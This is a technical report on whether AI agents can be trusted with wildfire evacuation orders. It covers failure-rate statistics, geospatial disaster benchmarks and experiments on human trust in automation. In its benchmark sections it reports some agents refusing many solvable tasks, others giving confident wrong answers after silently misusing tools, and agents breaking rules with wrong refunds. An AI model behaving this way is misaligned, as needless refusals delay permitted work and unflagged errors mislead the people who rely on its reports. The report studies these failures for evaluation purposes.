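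French railway engineers use the principle *globalement au moins aussi bon*, under which a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. Because gains in some respects can offset losses in others, an evacuation system could pass while leaving one zone less safe than before. The principle also requires a baseline for how well the existing system performs. Road authorities have one because crashes are frequent enough to measure, but a county that orders an evacuation every five years has hardly any record of how well its officers handle them.

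The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for roads in Great Britain to be safer overall. A vehicle could beat the average crash rate and still fall short of the careful driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. The Act doesn't turn the standard into a number, but someone can apply it to a single manoeuvre by asking whether a careful driver would have braked.

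For continuous control, the most useful starting point is a measured human baseline, checked against the careful-driver standard to make sure it isn't too low. For rare evacuation decisions, I would not expect any such comparison to provide much statistical evidence.

The county does better to derive a per-demand target from how often it will tolerate a disaster, and to use ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) to decide which further precautions to take. Experienced officers could still compare individual past orders with what a careful and competent colleague would have done, although they would learn little from a few good decisions about how often bad ones occur.

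### What a clean record proves

A system that has had no failures in n independent trials could still have a true failure rate p above zero. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

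Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. Showing that a system meets the per-demand ranges for SIL 1, 2, 3 and 4 takes roughly 30, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 failure-free trials respectively. The county's target of one failure in 200 fires requires 600 fires without a failure, which would take 3,000 years to accumulate. A hundred similar counties could pool their records and reach that number in 30 years, provided the software stayed the same throughout.

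To show through testing that an aircraft has no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

A system that only just meets a target of one error in 1,000 will nearly always fail such a test, because it has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without an error. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing, a system needs an error rate about one-thirteenth of the target.

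Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate for human driving in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles if the rate were close to the human one, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show the cars were safe by test driving alone before putting them on sale.

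Less severe events are more common, so testing their rate takes fewer miles. Drivers had about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and showing that a system matches that rate takes only 3.9 million miles without an injury. But a system that causes fewer injuries might still cause more deaths if its rare mistakes happen at high speed.

### Why 50,000 buildings can count as 249

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but a model's errors on buildings in the same flood tend to cluster, because the buildings share a satellite image, weather and terrain. With E events, m buildings in each and a within-event correlation ρ between errors, the effective number of independent cases is

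Em / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 50 floods with 1,000 buildings each and a correlation of 0.2, the denominator is 200.8, so the 50,000 buildings carry as much information as about 249 independent cases. If the model made no errors, treating the buildings as independent would give an upper bound of 0.006 per cent on the error rate. Accounting for clustering raises that bound to about 1.2 per cent, roughly 200 times as high.

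Adding buildings from the same floods barely helps. With 50 floods and a correlation of 0.2 between errors in the same flood, the effective sample size can't exceed 50 divided by 0.2, or 250. Showing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 600 floods. The correlation is also hard to estimate, because a test with no errors gives no information about it, so analysts have to use a value from weaker models or earlier versions. If they use 0.05 when the true value is 0.2, they will overstate the effective sample size almost fourfold.

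Angelidis and colleagues want developers to test on events the model hasn't seen, rather than on new images of familiar events. They also ask for repeated runs of each task, scored by pass^k, the probability that k independent runs are all correct. Repeated runs show whether an agent answers consistently, but five correct runs on one flood don't show how it would perform on other floods.

### What can stand in for missing trials

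A simulator can run thousands of fires in a day. Three thousand runs without a failure bound the failure rate only in the simulated county, which may lack the fault that matters in the real one. If the simulator and the software use the same outdated road layer, a bridge that closed last week will be open in both, and the test will miss the error. Replaying archived emergencies avoids some of these problems. Angelidis and colleagues point out that public archives hold the original requests, the images available at the time and the maps that analysts delivered. But a replay can't show how residents would have responded to a different order, and a model may have learned about a famous disaster during training.

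Fault trees let engineers calculate the chance of a rare failure from the chances of more common ones. For example, a warning might fail to reach Zone 7 if the camera and the satellite both miss the fire, or if the sirens and the phone alerts both fail. If each of the four fails independently once in 100 times, the warning fails about once in 5,000. But if the sirens and the phone masts also share a power supply that fails once in 200 fires, the warning fails about once in 190. An engineer who left the power supply off the tree would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of 26, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake.

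Fault trees work best for parts that wear out or break at a known rate. Design mistakes cause a failure every time the triggering conditions recur. The IEC accepts that nobody can in general quantify the probability of such failures, but it lets a developer claim the target failure rate after meeting all of the standard's requirements. A SIL rating is therefore partly a judgement about how carefully people built the system, and buyers shouldn't read it as a measured failure rate.

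A formal proof can cover every possible input, which testing cannot. Engineers might prove that the county's software never routes anyone over a bridge marked as closed. That proof would not show that a bridge marked as open is actually open, or that following the rule is enough to get people out alive.

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they give earlier warning. Every bad order that the duty officer stops is a near miss, and the county can count these orders without putting residents at risk. The count leaves out errors that she fails to notice, including zones that the software wrongly omits. It also predicts disasters only if the ratio of near misses to disasters stays stable, and new software can change that ratio.

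A safety case brings such evidence together in a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. Ladkin describes it as a record of the safety work with a demonstration that the work was sufficient. Its main advantage is that a critic can see which assumption each claim depends on. If the county's case relies on the sirens and phones failing independently, a critic can check whether they share a power supply. But a stated assumption may still be false, and an author who wants approval has little reason to look for false ones.

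### Whether these methods work for learned models

Regulators already doubt that testing alone can show conventional software is safe. According to a report on software licensing from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, it is widely accepted that a safety assessment must also consider how people specified, designed and coded the program. Much of that evidence is missing for a learned model. Engineers write the training program, but the model's behaviour comes from the data, and no document specifies what smoke looks like in every light. An inspector can check how the developer collected the data and trained the model, but cannot trace a particular evacuation order back to a requirement.

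Models also behave less consistently than the flight software for which regulators wrote these rules. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose faster. Their measures include whether an agent gives the same result when someone repeats a task or rewords the instructions. Testing one wording does not cover the others, so the number of conditions to test grows quickly.

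Under IEC 61508, a developer who modifies a system must return to an earlier stage of the safety work. A supplier that replaces its model every few months may never accumulate 3,000 clean trials on the version in use. It can still use old results if it shows that the new model behaves similarly, for example by running both versions on the same archived fires.

The methods work better for the equipment around the model. Engineers can build a fault tree for the sirens, and they can prove properties of a short program that blocks any order to send people over a bridge that has no recent sensor reading. They can then treat the model as a component that will sometimes fail, as the FAA requires for every part of an aircraft. If the model proposes a dangerous route once in 100 fires and the blocking program misses one such route in 100, a dangerous order goes out once in 10,000 fires.

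This also reduces the testing needed. Showing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 directly takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, while showing 1 in 100 takes about 300 for each part. The reduction depends on the two parts failing independently. If the bridge sensor fails in the same smoke that causes the model's errors, the blocking program may miss most of the dangerous routes, and the combined rate could be close to 1 in 100 again.

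## Benchmark tests of AI agents on maps, satellite images and disasters

A supplier selling an AI agent to the county will probably quote a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test tasks that the agent gets right. Research groups now publish such tests for agents that work with maps and satellite images, including a few for disasters. On the disaster tests, the best general-purpose models have got between half and two-thirds of the answers right, far below the targets in the previous section. The scores also leave out much of what the county needs to know, such as whether an agent gives the same answer twice and whether it detects when its data can't support an answer.

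Angelidis and colleagues looked for this missing information in twelve benchmark studies. They chose peer-reviewed studies from January 2024 to September 2026 that gave separate results for each model or set-up, plus one workshop paper whose scoring method another study had reused. The evidence is incomplete because they left out other preprints, and it is not fully independent because three of the twelve studies reuse another benchmark's tasks or software.

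The benchmarks differ so much in their tasks and marking that an agent scoring 60 per cent on one may be worse than one scoring 40 per cent on another. Angelidis and colleagues therefore compared results only within each study, for example two models on the same questions or one model on short and long tasks. They took all the figures from the original papers and did not rerun any agents.

Calibration figures are missing, only one of the twelve studies repeated its runs, and only three included unanswerable tasks. In the other nine, an agent that declines to answer because smoke covers the street gets no points, the same as one that guesses wrong. A guess might be right, so developers who choose agents by these scores will tend to favour those that guess.

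### DORA, a test built from 45 disasters

*Can LLM Agents Respond to Disasters?* (Wang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced DORA, the benchmark closest to the county's work. Experts wrote its 515 tasks about 45 real events, including floods, wildfires, earthquakes and landslides. For each task, an agent receives a question, images and map layers, and a library of 108 software tools. It has to choose the tools, run them in a workable order and return an answer.

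In one task, a kindergarten has collapsed in an earthquake in Noto, Japan, and the agent must find the shortest undamaged road from there to the nearest hospital or clinic. It has to look up the buildings, mark the intact roads on a satellite image, turn them into a network and compare the routes. The correct answer is a clinic 696 metres away.

Wang and colleagues tested 13 models. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored highest, at 53.7 per cent, and Qwen3.5-397B, MiMo-V2-Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B scored between 51 and 54 per cent. These six scores are too close for one run of each model to show which is best. GPT-5.4 scored 47.6 per cent, and the weakest model, Qwen3.5-35B, scored 24.0 per cent. When Gemini 3.0 Flash had to answer from the images without tools, it scored only 18.6 per cent.

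The experts' sequences of tool calls scored only 80.5 per cent, because the tools that detect damage and water in images make mistakes even when used properly. About 27 of the 46 points that Gemini 3.0 Flash lost therefore reflect how the agent used the tools, and a better language model could recover them. About 20 points would be lost even with the experts' sequences, and recovering those would take better image recognition.

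The scoring is also lenient for emergency use. A count or area passes if it is within 20 per cent of the reference, and a location passes if it is within 20 pixels, which is 200 metres on the coarsest images. An outline passes if its overlap with the true outline is at least half of the total area the two cover, so a flood map that misses half the flood can count as correct. Answers with several parts earn partial credit, so 53.7 per cent is an average mark, and the share of fully correct answers could be lower.

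Agents fell further behind the experts on longer tasks. The table compares the expert sequences with the best of five agents in each group.

| Tool calls in the expert sequence | Number of tasks | Gap to the best agent, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 109 | 7 |
| 4–5 | 150 | 22 |
| 6–7 | 92 | 19 |
| 8–10 | 94 | 34 |
| 11 or more | 70 | 56 |

Some decline is to be expected because errors accumulate. If an agent got each step right 95 per cent of the time and any mistake ruined the answer, it would complete 86 per cent of three-step tasks correctly and 57 per cent of eleven-step tasks. But the groups differ in more than length. DORA's longest tasks tend to be situation reports that combine maps, charts and text, and Wang and colleagues found that agents coped better with long tasks when they could repeat the same few tools. An evacuation plan that combines a fire outline, population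 figures, roads and shelters would probably require many steps and a variety of tools.

### How a finished run can produce a wrong map

The agent gave a tool the wrong intermediate map in 38.5 per cent of the failures that Wang and colleagues analysed. In the Noto task, for example, an agent might build its road network from a map of all roads instead of the map of intact ones. Every tool would run without an error and the agent would save a route file, but the route could cross a collapsed road.

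Another 14.3 per cent of failures came from outdated codes. For example, a damage map might use code 1 for intact buildings, 2 for damaged buildings and 3 for destroyed buildings. The agent runs a tool that picks out the destroyed buildings, producing a new map that uses 255 for them and 0 for everything else. If the agent then searches the new map for code 3, it finds nothing and may report that no buildings were destroyed.

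Wang and colleagues also gave three models the experts' list of tools in the correct order. The share of runs that matched the expert sequence exactly rose by 26 to 29 percentage points, but final scores rose by only 1.1 points for Gemma 4 31B, 2.0 for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 4.4 for MiniMax-M2.7. The models still had to supply the file names, damage codes and pixel sizes, and often got them wrong.

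Angelidis and colleagues found similar gaps in other benchmarks. On ThinkGeo, a test that uses satellite and aerial images, GPT-4o chose the right tool at 67.7 per cent of steps but gave the right final answer to only 9.8 per cent of questions about ordinary photographs. In the Geo-OLM study, an agent framework running GPT-4o completed 79.7 per cent of its tasks but scored only 25.4 per cent for making the right calls with the right inputs. On 120 questions about an earthquake in Turkey, every agent running GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini completed every task, but their scores for correct calls ranged from 58 to 96 per cent. These are old models, so the gaps may have narrowed, but a supplier's "task completion rate" doesn't show how many maps were right.

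*GeoFaham* (2026), which tests agents on 40 tasks from 17 disaster records, points out that valid solutions can use different tools in a different order, so a mismatch with the expert's tools does not prove an answer wrong either. It also warns that a fluent answer may rest on the wrong disaster area, image dates or coordinate system. A duty officer is unlikely to spot such an error from the final recommendation alone, so she would also need to see the intermediate maps.

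Tasks that combine several kinds of data were harder still. In DORA, Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 59.2 per cent on tasks that used only ordinary images, 34.1 per cent on those that added radar, and 27.9 per cent on those that added map layers such as roads and hospitals. These groups contain different tasks, so the extra data may not explain the whole drop. The two lower scores are a better guide to the county's work than the overall average, because the county can't plan an evacuation without a road layer and may need radar to see through smoke.

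### Refusing impossible requests

Satellite data often lacks the information needed to answer a user's question. Angelidis and colleagues list several physical causes, including cloud or smoke over the area, pixels too coarse to show the object, and no image taken since the disaster. An agent acting without human review has to recognise these cases itself.

*GeoBenchX* (Krechetova and Kochedykov, 2025) mixes solvable mapping tasks with deliberately unsolvable ones. The version that Angelidis and colleagues analysed has 123 solvable and 79 unsolvable tasks, and the agent can call a tool to reject a task. *GeoNatureAgent Benchmark* (Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues, 2026) has 93 environmental tasks in Spain and Portugal, including impossible ones such as analysing a municipality that doesn't exist. MapEval, a test of map-search tools, has 20 unanswerable questions. On each benchmark,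 a less accurate model was better at refusing the tasks that couldn't be done.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Impossible tasks handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoBenchX | Claude Sonnet 4 (most accurate) | 55% | 17% |
| GeoBenchX | o4-mini (best at refusing) | 51% | 90% |
| GeoNatureAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 (most accurate) | 60.8% | 50% |
| GeoNatureAgent | Gemini 2.5 Pro (best at refusing) | 48.0% | 72% |
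| MapEval | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (most accurate) | 64.0% | 55% |
| MapEval | Gemini 1.5 Pro (best at refusing) | 43.3% | 65% |

The accuracy figures for GeoBenchX cover only solvable tasks, while the other two benchmarks count every task.

An agent can get a high refusal score by refusing too often. On GeoBenchX, o4-mini rejected 49 per cent of all tasks, including what Angelidis and colleagues estimate was about 23 per cent of the solvable ones. If the county used such an agent, every needless refusal would delay an order while the duty officer dealt with it. Benchmarks therefore need to report wrongful refusals as well as correct ones.

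Some of the differences between models are also based on very few tasks. Diaz-Ireland and colleagues ran each model three times, and all nine scores on impossible requests are consistent with six tasks per run. If so, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 13 of 18 attempts correctly and Claude Sonnet 4 handled 9, a small difference that could easily be due to chance.

The data are too limited to establish Angelidis and colleagues' conclusion that capability does not predict abstention. The rank correlations between the two on the three benchmarks were −0.25, 0.33 and 0.50, none statistically significant. With only eight models, as on GeoBenchX, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.74 to be significant, so the tests could easily have missed a real relationship. It is safer to conclude that a buyer shouldn't infer how well a model refuses from its accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, came first on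 GeoBenchX's solvable tasks and last on its impossible ones.

The impossible requests in GeoNatureAgent are also easier to recognise than many that arise in a disaster. An agent can tell that a municipality doesn't exist when its search returns nothing. But if smoke hides a road in an image, the file still opens and the road-detection tool still produces a map, so the agent has to judge for itself that the map is worthless.

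### Retries and newer models

An agent that fails can read its error message and try again. Angelidis and colleagues measured the effect of these retries on UnivEARTH, a set of yes/no questions that agents answer by writing code to analyse satellite data. On its first attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 40.0 per cent of the questions correctly and 15.7 per cent wrongly, and gave no valid answer to the rest. After two rounds of retries, it answered 64.5 per cent correctly and 26.0 per cent wrongly.

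A supplier could report the effect of the retries as a gain of 24.5 points, although about 30 per cent of the new answers were wrong and accuracy among the answers given stayed at just over 70 per cent. Replacing crashes with this mix of right and wrong answers may make a system that acts alone worse overall. A crash is visible, so the system can pass the case to a person, whereas a wrong answer looks the same as a right one. If the agent acted on every answer, the retries would have raised its harmful mistakes from about 16 to 26 in every 100 cases.

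UnivEARTH also shows how quickly these scores go out of date. According to *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026), Google's evaluation of its own system, the best models of early 2025 scored about 33 per cent on an earlier set of 140 questions, which is worse than random guessing. The models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3. More than 58 per cent of attempts to run code failed, largely because the models made up dataset names. Google's evaluation found that current models behave very differently, and it treats UnivEARTH as saturated, meaning that the test is too easy to distinguish good systems from better ones.

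Developers have released stronger models since Wang and colleagues tested theirs, so DORA scores may rise in the same way. But an agent could score nearly perfectly on a benchmark and still fail to stop when the images are no use, which is the failure that matters most to the county. Google's evaluation tests whether an agent can find and process the right images. It lets the agent answer "Inconclusive" but always marks that answer wrong.

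### Whether special training would carry over to a new disaster

Developers can also train a system specifically for disaster work. In *GeoDisaster*, Hasan, Verma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,921 tasks, including finding routes around floods and assessing damaged buildings, and trained a team of agents on most of them. A coordinating agent gives jobs to three specialist agents, which handle images, mapping and planning. Each job specifies the output and evidence it requires, so software can detect many errors as soon as a specialist makes them.

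The trained team, built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, reached an answer accuracy of 90.1, compared with 62.0 for GPT-5.5, 60.5 for GPT-5 and 60.2 for GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.5 when working alone, and dividing the work between specialists raised this only to 22.9. Training on corrected examples raised the team's score to 82.4, and reinforcement learning, which rewarded agents for meeting the requirements of each job, raised it to 90.1.

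So most of the gain came from training on tasks that closely resembled the test. Hasan and colleagues drew the 2,629 training tasks and 292 test tasks from the same five families. The agents had been trained with the same tools and answer formats used in the test, while GPT-5.5 had only written descriptions of the tools. If both sets include tasks from the same disaster, the agents may also have trained on other images of a flood that appears in the test.

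Hasan and colleagues tested their trained team of agents on a second benchmark, OpenEarthAgent, where it scored 85.2, against 43.9 for GPT-5. They present this as evidence that the gains transfer, but their training data included examples from OpenEarthAgent's training set, so the result doesn't show how the agents would perform on unfamiliar tasks.

There is also some evidence that spatial training can work in more than one place. In *GeoResponder*, Zguir, Ofli and Imran (2025) trained a language model on road networks, coordinates and access to hospitals and shelters. The model outperformed general models in four cities with different street layouts. But a new disaster brings different problems, such as unfamiliar building types, images from a different satellite or roads buried under mud.

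Some of the GeoDisaster gain would probably carry over to a new disaster, because an agent calls a routing tool the same way in any flood. But the 90 per cent figure is best read as an estimate for similar tasks. A better test would keep whole disasters out of the training data, as Angelidis and colleagues recommend, and preferably some regions and sensors too.

### Getting the right answer every time

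A single accuracy figure can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails at random. One measure that can is pass^k, the chance that k runs are all correct. If a tester runs a task n times and c of the runs are correct, the usual estimate is the number of ways to choose k correct runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose four out of five runs are correct. The estimate of pass^1 is then 4/5, or 0.8. Six of the ten possible pairs include only correct runs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Four of the ten possible groups of three include only correct runs, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.4.

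Two agents that both score 80 per cent can differ greatly on this measure. An agent that always solves the same 80 tasks in every 100 has a pass^3 of 80 per cent, while one with an 80 per cent chance on each task every time has a pass^3 of only 51 per cent. The county could learn which tasks the first agent fails and leave those to the duty officer, but the second agent could fail on any task. If the second agent had to revise an evacuation plan six times during a fire, with the same independent chance of success each time, it would get all six versions right in only about a quarter of fires.

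Rabanser and colleagues treat repeatability as one part of a broader measure of reliability, which has twelve metrics across four dimensions. They tested general-purpose agents on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They ran each task five times, wrote five rewordings of every instruction, and made tools fail at random with a probability of 20 per cent.

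| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use similar steps and cost about the same | Outcomes varied between runs for all models; smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so |
| Robustness | How much accuracy falls after tool faults, format changes or rewording | Most models coped with faults and format changes, but many were sensitive to rewording |
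| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate and separates successes from failures | Calibration improved clearly in recent models; separation improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the breach is | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the commonest breach |

The 15 models date from early 2024 to mid-2026. Six came from OpenAI (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 in two settings and GPT-5.5), four from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash) and five from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7). Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy over that period. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier. If so,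 a county might get more dependable results from an agent that chooses among a few prepared evacuation plans than from one that writes a new plan each time.

Consistency alone is not a reason to trust an agent. Rabanser and colleagues calculate the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, while one that fails every time scores 1, the maximum. The researchers designed the metric to be independent of accuracy, so a buyer has to check both consistency and accuracy, or use pass^k, which counts only repeated success.

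The findings on predictability matter most for selective autonomy. A well-calibrated agent can still be useless for this purpose. If it is right 80 per cent of the time and reports 80 per cent confidence on every task, the county cannot tell which orders to check. GAIA suggests that newer models are not necessarily better at telling their successes from their failures.

Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from the overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare but disastrous action. They used only one agent design per benchmark and relied on a language model to judge rule breaches. Neither benchmark involves maps, so the results are more useful for deciding what the county should measure than for predicting what it would find.

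Rabanser and colleagues also found that faulty tests can distort the results. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. When Rabanser's team removed those tasks, the agents' measured calibration improved, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. A spatial benchmark built on an outdated road map would have the same problem.

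### From an archived disaster to a live one

In a live emergency, someone must first work out which data are relevant and whether they are current. *EarthVerse* (2026) points out that DORA supplies a declared set of relevant observations and layers. This spares the agent much of that work. An agent in the county's office might have to choose between two road maps, discover that one predates a bridge closure and notice that a weather station has stopped reporting.

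Speed also matters more in a live event than in the main DORA scores. When Gemma 4 31B wrote a full plan before acting, its score rose by 3.2 points, but its average time per task rose from 80 to 179 seconds. The higher score would be worth the delay in a slow fire, but in a fast one, an extra 99 seconds per zone would add 33 minutes if the agent handled twenty zones one after another.

An agent responding to a live fire also needs forecasts, but DORA's tasks mostly concern damage that has already happened. *Empowering LLM Agents with Geospatial Awareness* (2025) notes that general language models can describe how a wildfire behaves but struggle to predict quantities such as the heat it gives off. The paper therefore gives its agent measurements from live databases. Tests on archived disasters also leave out the traffic that the agent's own evacuation order would create.

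*GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (Diaz-Ireland, 2026) expands the earlier benchmark to 103 tasks and provides software that lets other organisations substitute their own tools and questions. The county could at least use the software to test agents on its own road maps, including roads with missing data, where the right response is to refuse.

Even a perfect score on DORA would not show that a system meets the county's target. By the rule of three, 515 correct answers out of 515 would show only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 170, and only if the tasks were independent. The tasks come from 45 disasters, only four of them wildfires. If each disaster counts as one demand, as the county's target requires, a perfect score shows only that the system fails in fewer than about 1 disaster in 15, while the county's limit is 1 in 200.

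## Experiments on how people follow, check and overrule machine advice

If the best agents get a third or more of disaster questions wrong, someone has to catch the mistakes. So far this report has used invented catch rates for the duty officer, 60 per cent when careful and 10 per cent when inattentive, to illustrate the arithmetic. Experiments have measured some real rates and also show what makes people accept a machine's decision, which matters as much for the residents who receive an order as for the officer who checks it.

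### Following a robot through smoke

Robinette and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had 26 people interact with a guide robot in an ordinary task, then minutes later staged an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms. Each person could follow the robot or ignore it. All 26 followed it, including the half who had seen it guide badly in the earlier task.

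With so few people, the true share who would refuse could be as high as 11 per cent, or 21 per cent among the 13 who had just seen the robot fail. Even so, a recent failure did not put people off. In smaller follow-up studies the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave by the way they had come in. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as saying that only errors during the emergency itself persuaded anyone to stop following the robot, and some people kept following it even then.

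The researchers suggested that participants may have felt no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. Many were also young students, who may trust technology more than other people do. A real fire would remove some of these reasons, so the proportion of residents who would obey is probably lower than the 26 out of 26 in the experiment.

### Why people abandon some algorithms and prefer others

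People in other experiments were much less forgiving of a machine's mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a human make them, both or neither. Participants then chose whose future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

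In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimating a quantity from a picture and predicting which songs would be popular. The preference was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professionals who forecast regularly, which made their forecasts less accurate.

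| Experiment | What people knew about the machine | The alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinette and colleagues, staged emergency | Half had just seen it guide badly | Finding their own way out | All followed |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Some had watched it make errors | A human forecaster | Those who had watched it chose it less often |
| Logg and colleagues, lay people | That the advice came from an algorithm | Advice from another person | They gave the algorithm more weight |
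| Logg and colleagues, own estimate | That the advice came from an algorithm | Their own judgement | The preference weakened |

One explanation for these results is that people stop relying on a machine when they have seen it fail, have time to think and have an alternative they believe in. The best evidence that time matters comes from Robinette's team. In versions of their experiment without the emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, according to Computerworld New Zealand (2016). But this explanation is an inference across experiments, because the forecasting studies differed from the robot studies in many other ways.

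A family in the county that is ordered to evacuate when there is smoke over the ridge is in roughly the same position as Robinette's participants. At a public meeting in January about last summer's needless evacuation, the same family is closer to Dietvorst's participants. They might obey the system in August and vote to scrap it in winter. An experienced duty officer may resemble Logg's professionals, who gave too little weight to good advice.

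People's willingness to follow an algorithm also depends on the kind of decision. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that over a billion people use Google Maps instead of older ways of finding a route, while people resist algorithms for medical decisions and for tasks that seem subjective. An evacuation order includes a route and a judgement about whose homes to put at risk, and residents may accept a machine's choice of route more readily than its judgement about homes.

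*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies of paid forecasting in which people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. An officer who can move a zone boundary may therefore accept a plan she would otherwise have refused, but she may move the wrong boundary.

### Whether a person and an AI do better together

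*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. This finding runs against the usual case for human review, which is that a person and a machine make different mistakes, so the pair should do better than either.

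Pairs of a person and an AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better partner working alone, according to Martech Zone. If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen result from a pair would beat one from the better partner about 44 per cent of the time. Martech Zone wrongly describes the finding as pairs doing worse than either partner alone, since a pair can do better than the average person and still do worse than the AI.

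The type of task and the relative skill of people and AI both made a large difference. Pairing people with AI tended to worsen results on decisions and showed more promise for creating content. It improved results when people were better at the task than the AI, and worsened them when the AI was better. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) reports that giving people the final say made results worse in a task of detecting fake reviews, where the AI alone was 73 per cent accurate.

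The review threshold predicts the second pattern, because when the machine is rarely wrong, a reviewer's false overrides easily outweigh the few errors she catches.

The county may still have good reason to keep the officer, because the agents tested on DORA were often wrong and an officer who knows the roads may well beat them. The comparison with "the better of the two" also depends on knowing in advance which is better, and a county with one dangerous fire every five years may not know. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so most of the AI in them is much older than anything the county would buy.

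### Automation bias and the operator's remaining work

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. It can lead an officer to approve a route over a closed bridge because the software proposed it, or to overlook a zone that the software left out. Loss of vigilance makes both kinds of mistake worse, since people who watch for rare events for a long time gradually stop noticing them.

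If the software is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the county decides on twenty zones every five years, an officer will see a wrong order about once in 25 years, so she could approve every order for her whole career and still have a clean record.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which are the hardest part of the job. She must handle these with less practice, because the machine now does the routine work that kept up her skills. She must also judge whether the machine is right, although the designers may have installed it because it made better decisions than she did.

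*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites a 2025 study of endoscopy by Budzyń et al. in which doctors who had repeatedly deferred to AI became worse at diagnosis without it. The county's officer may likewise be out of practice if, after years of relying on the software, she has to plan an evacuation it can't handle.

### Choosing a target in twenty seconds

Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, came closest to measuring how a rushed reviewer responds to spatial advice. Thirty-two people wearing headsets stood in a two-floor building and had 20 seconds to pick the best of four targets based on distance and other criteria. A simulated AI suggested a target in half the trials. Of every eight suggestions, five were the best choice, two were mediocre and one was the worst.

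Every participant used both a flat map of the building and an "X-ray" view that showed the targets in their real positions behind the walls. They followed an average of 1.41 of the three poor suggestions with the X-ray view and 0.72 with the map, which means they caught roughly 53 per cent of the poor suggestions with the X-ray view and 76 per cent with the map. Liu and colleagues had expected the X-ray view to help, because people wouldn't have to match a map to the building around them.

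How often people reject poor suggestions means little unless we also know how often they reject good ones. Someone who ignored the AI and picked at random would avoid three-quarters of the poor suggestions, about the same as the map users, but would also reject three-quarters of the good ones. The map users rejected at most about 17 per cent of the good ones, and the X-ray users about 33 per cent. So the X-ray view made people worse at both rejecting poor suggestions and accepting good ones, and they were no less confident.

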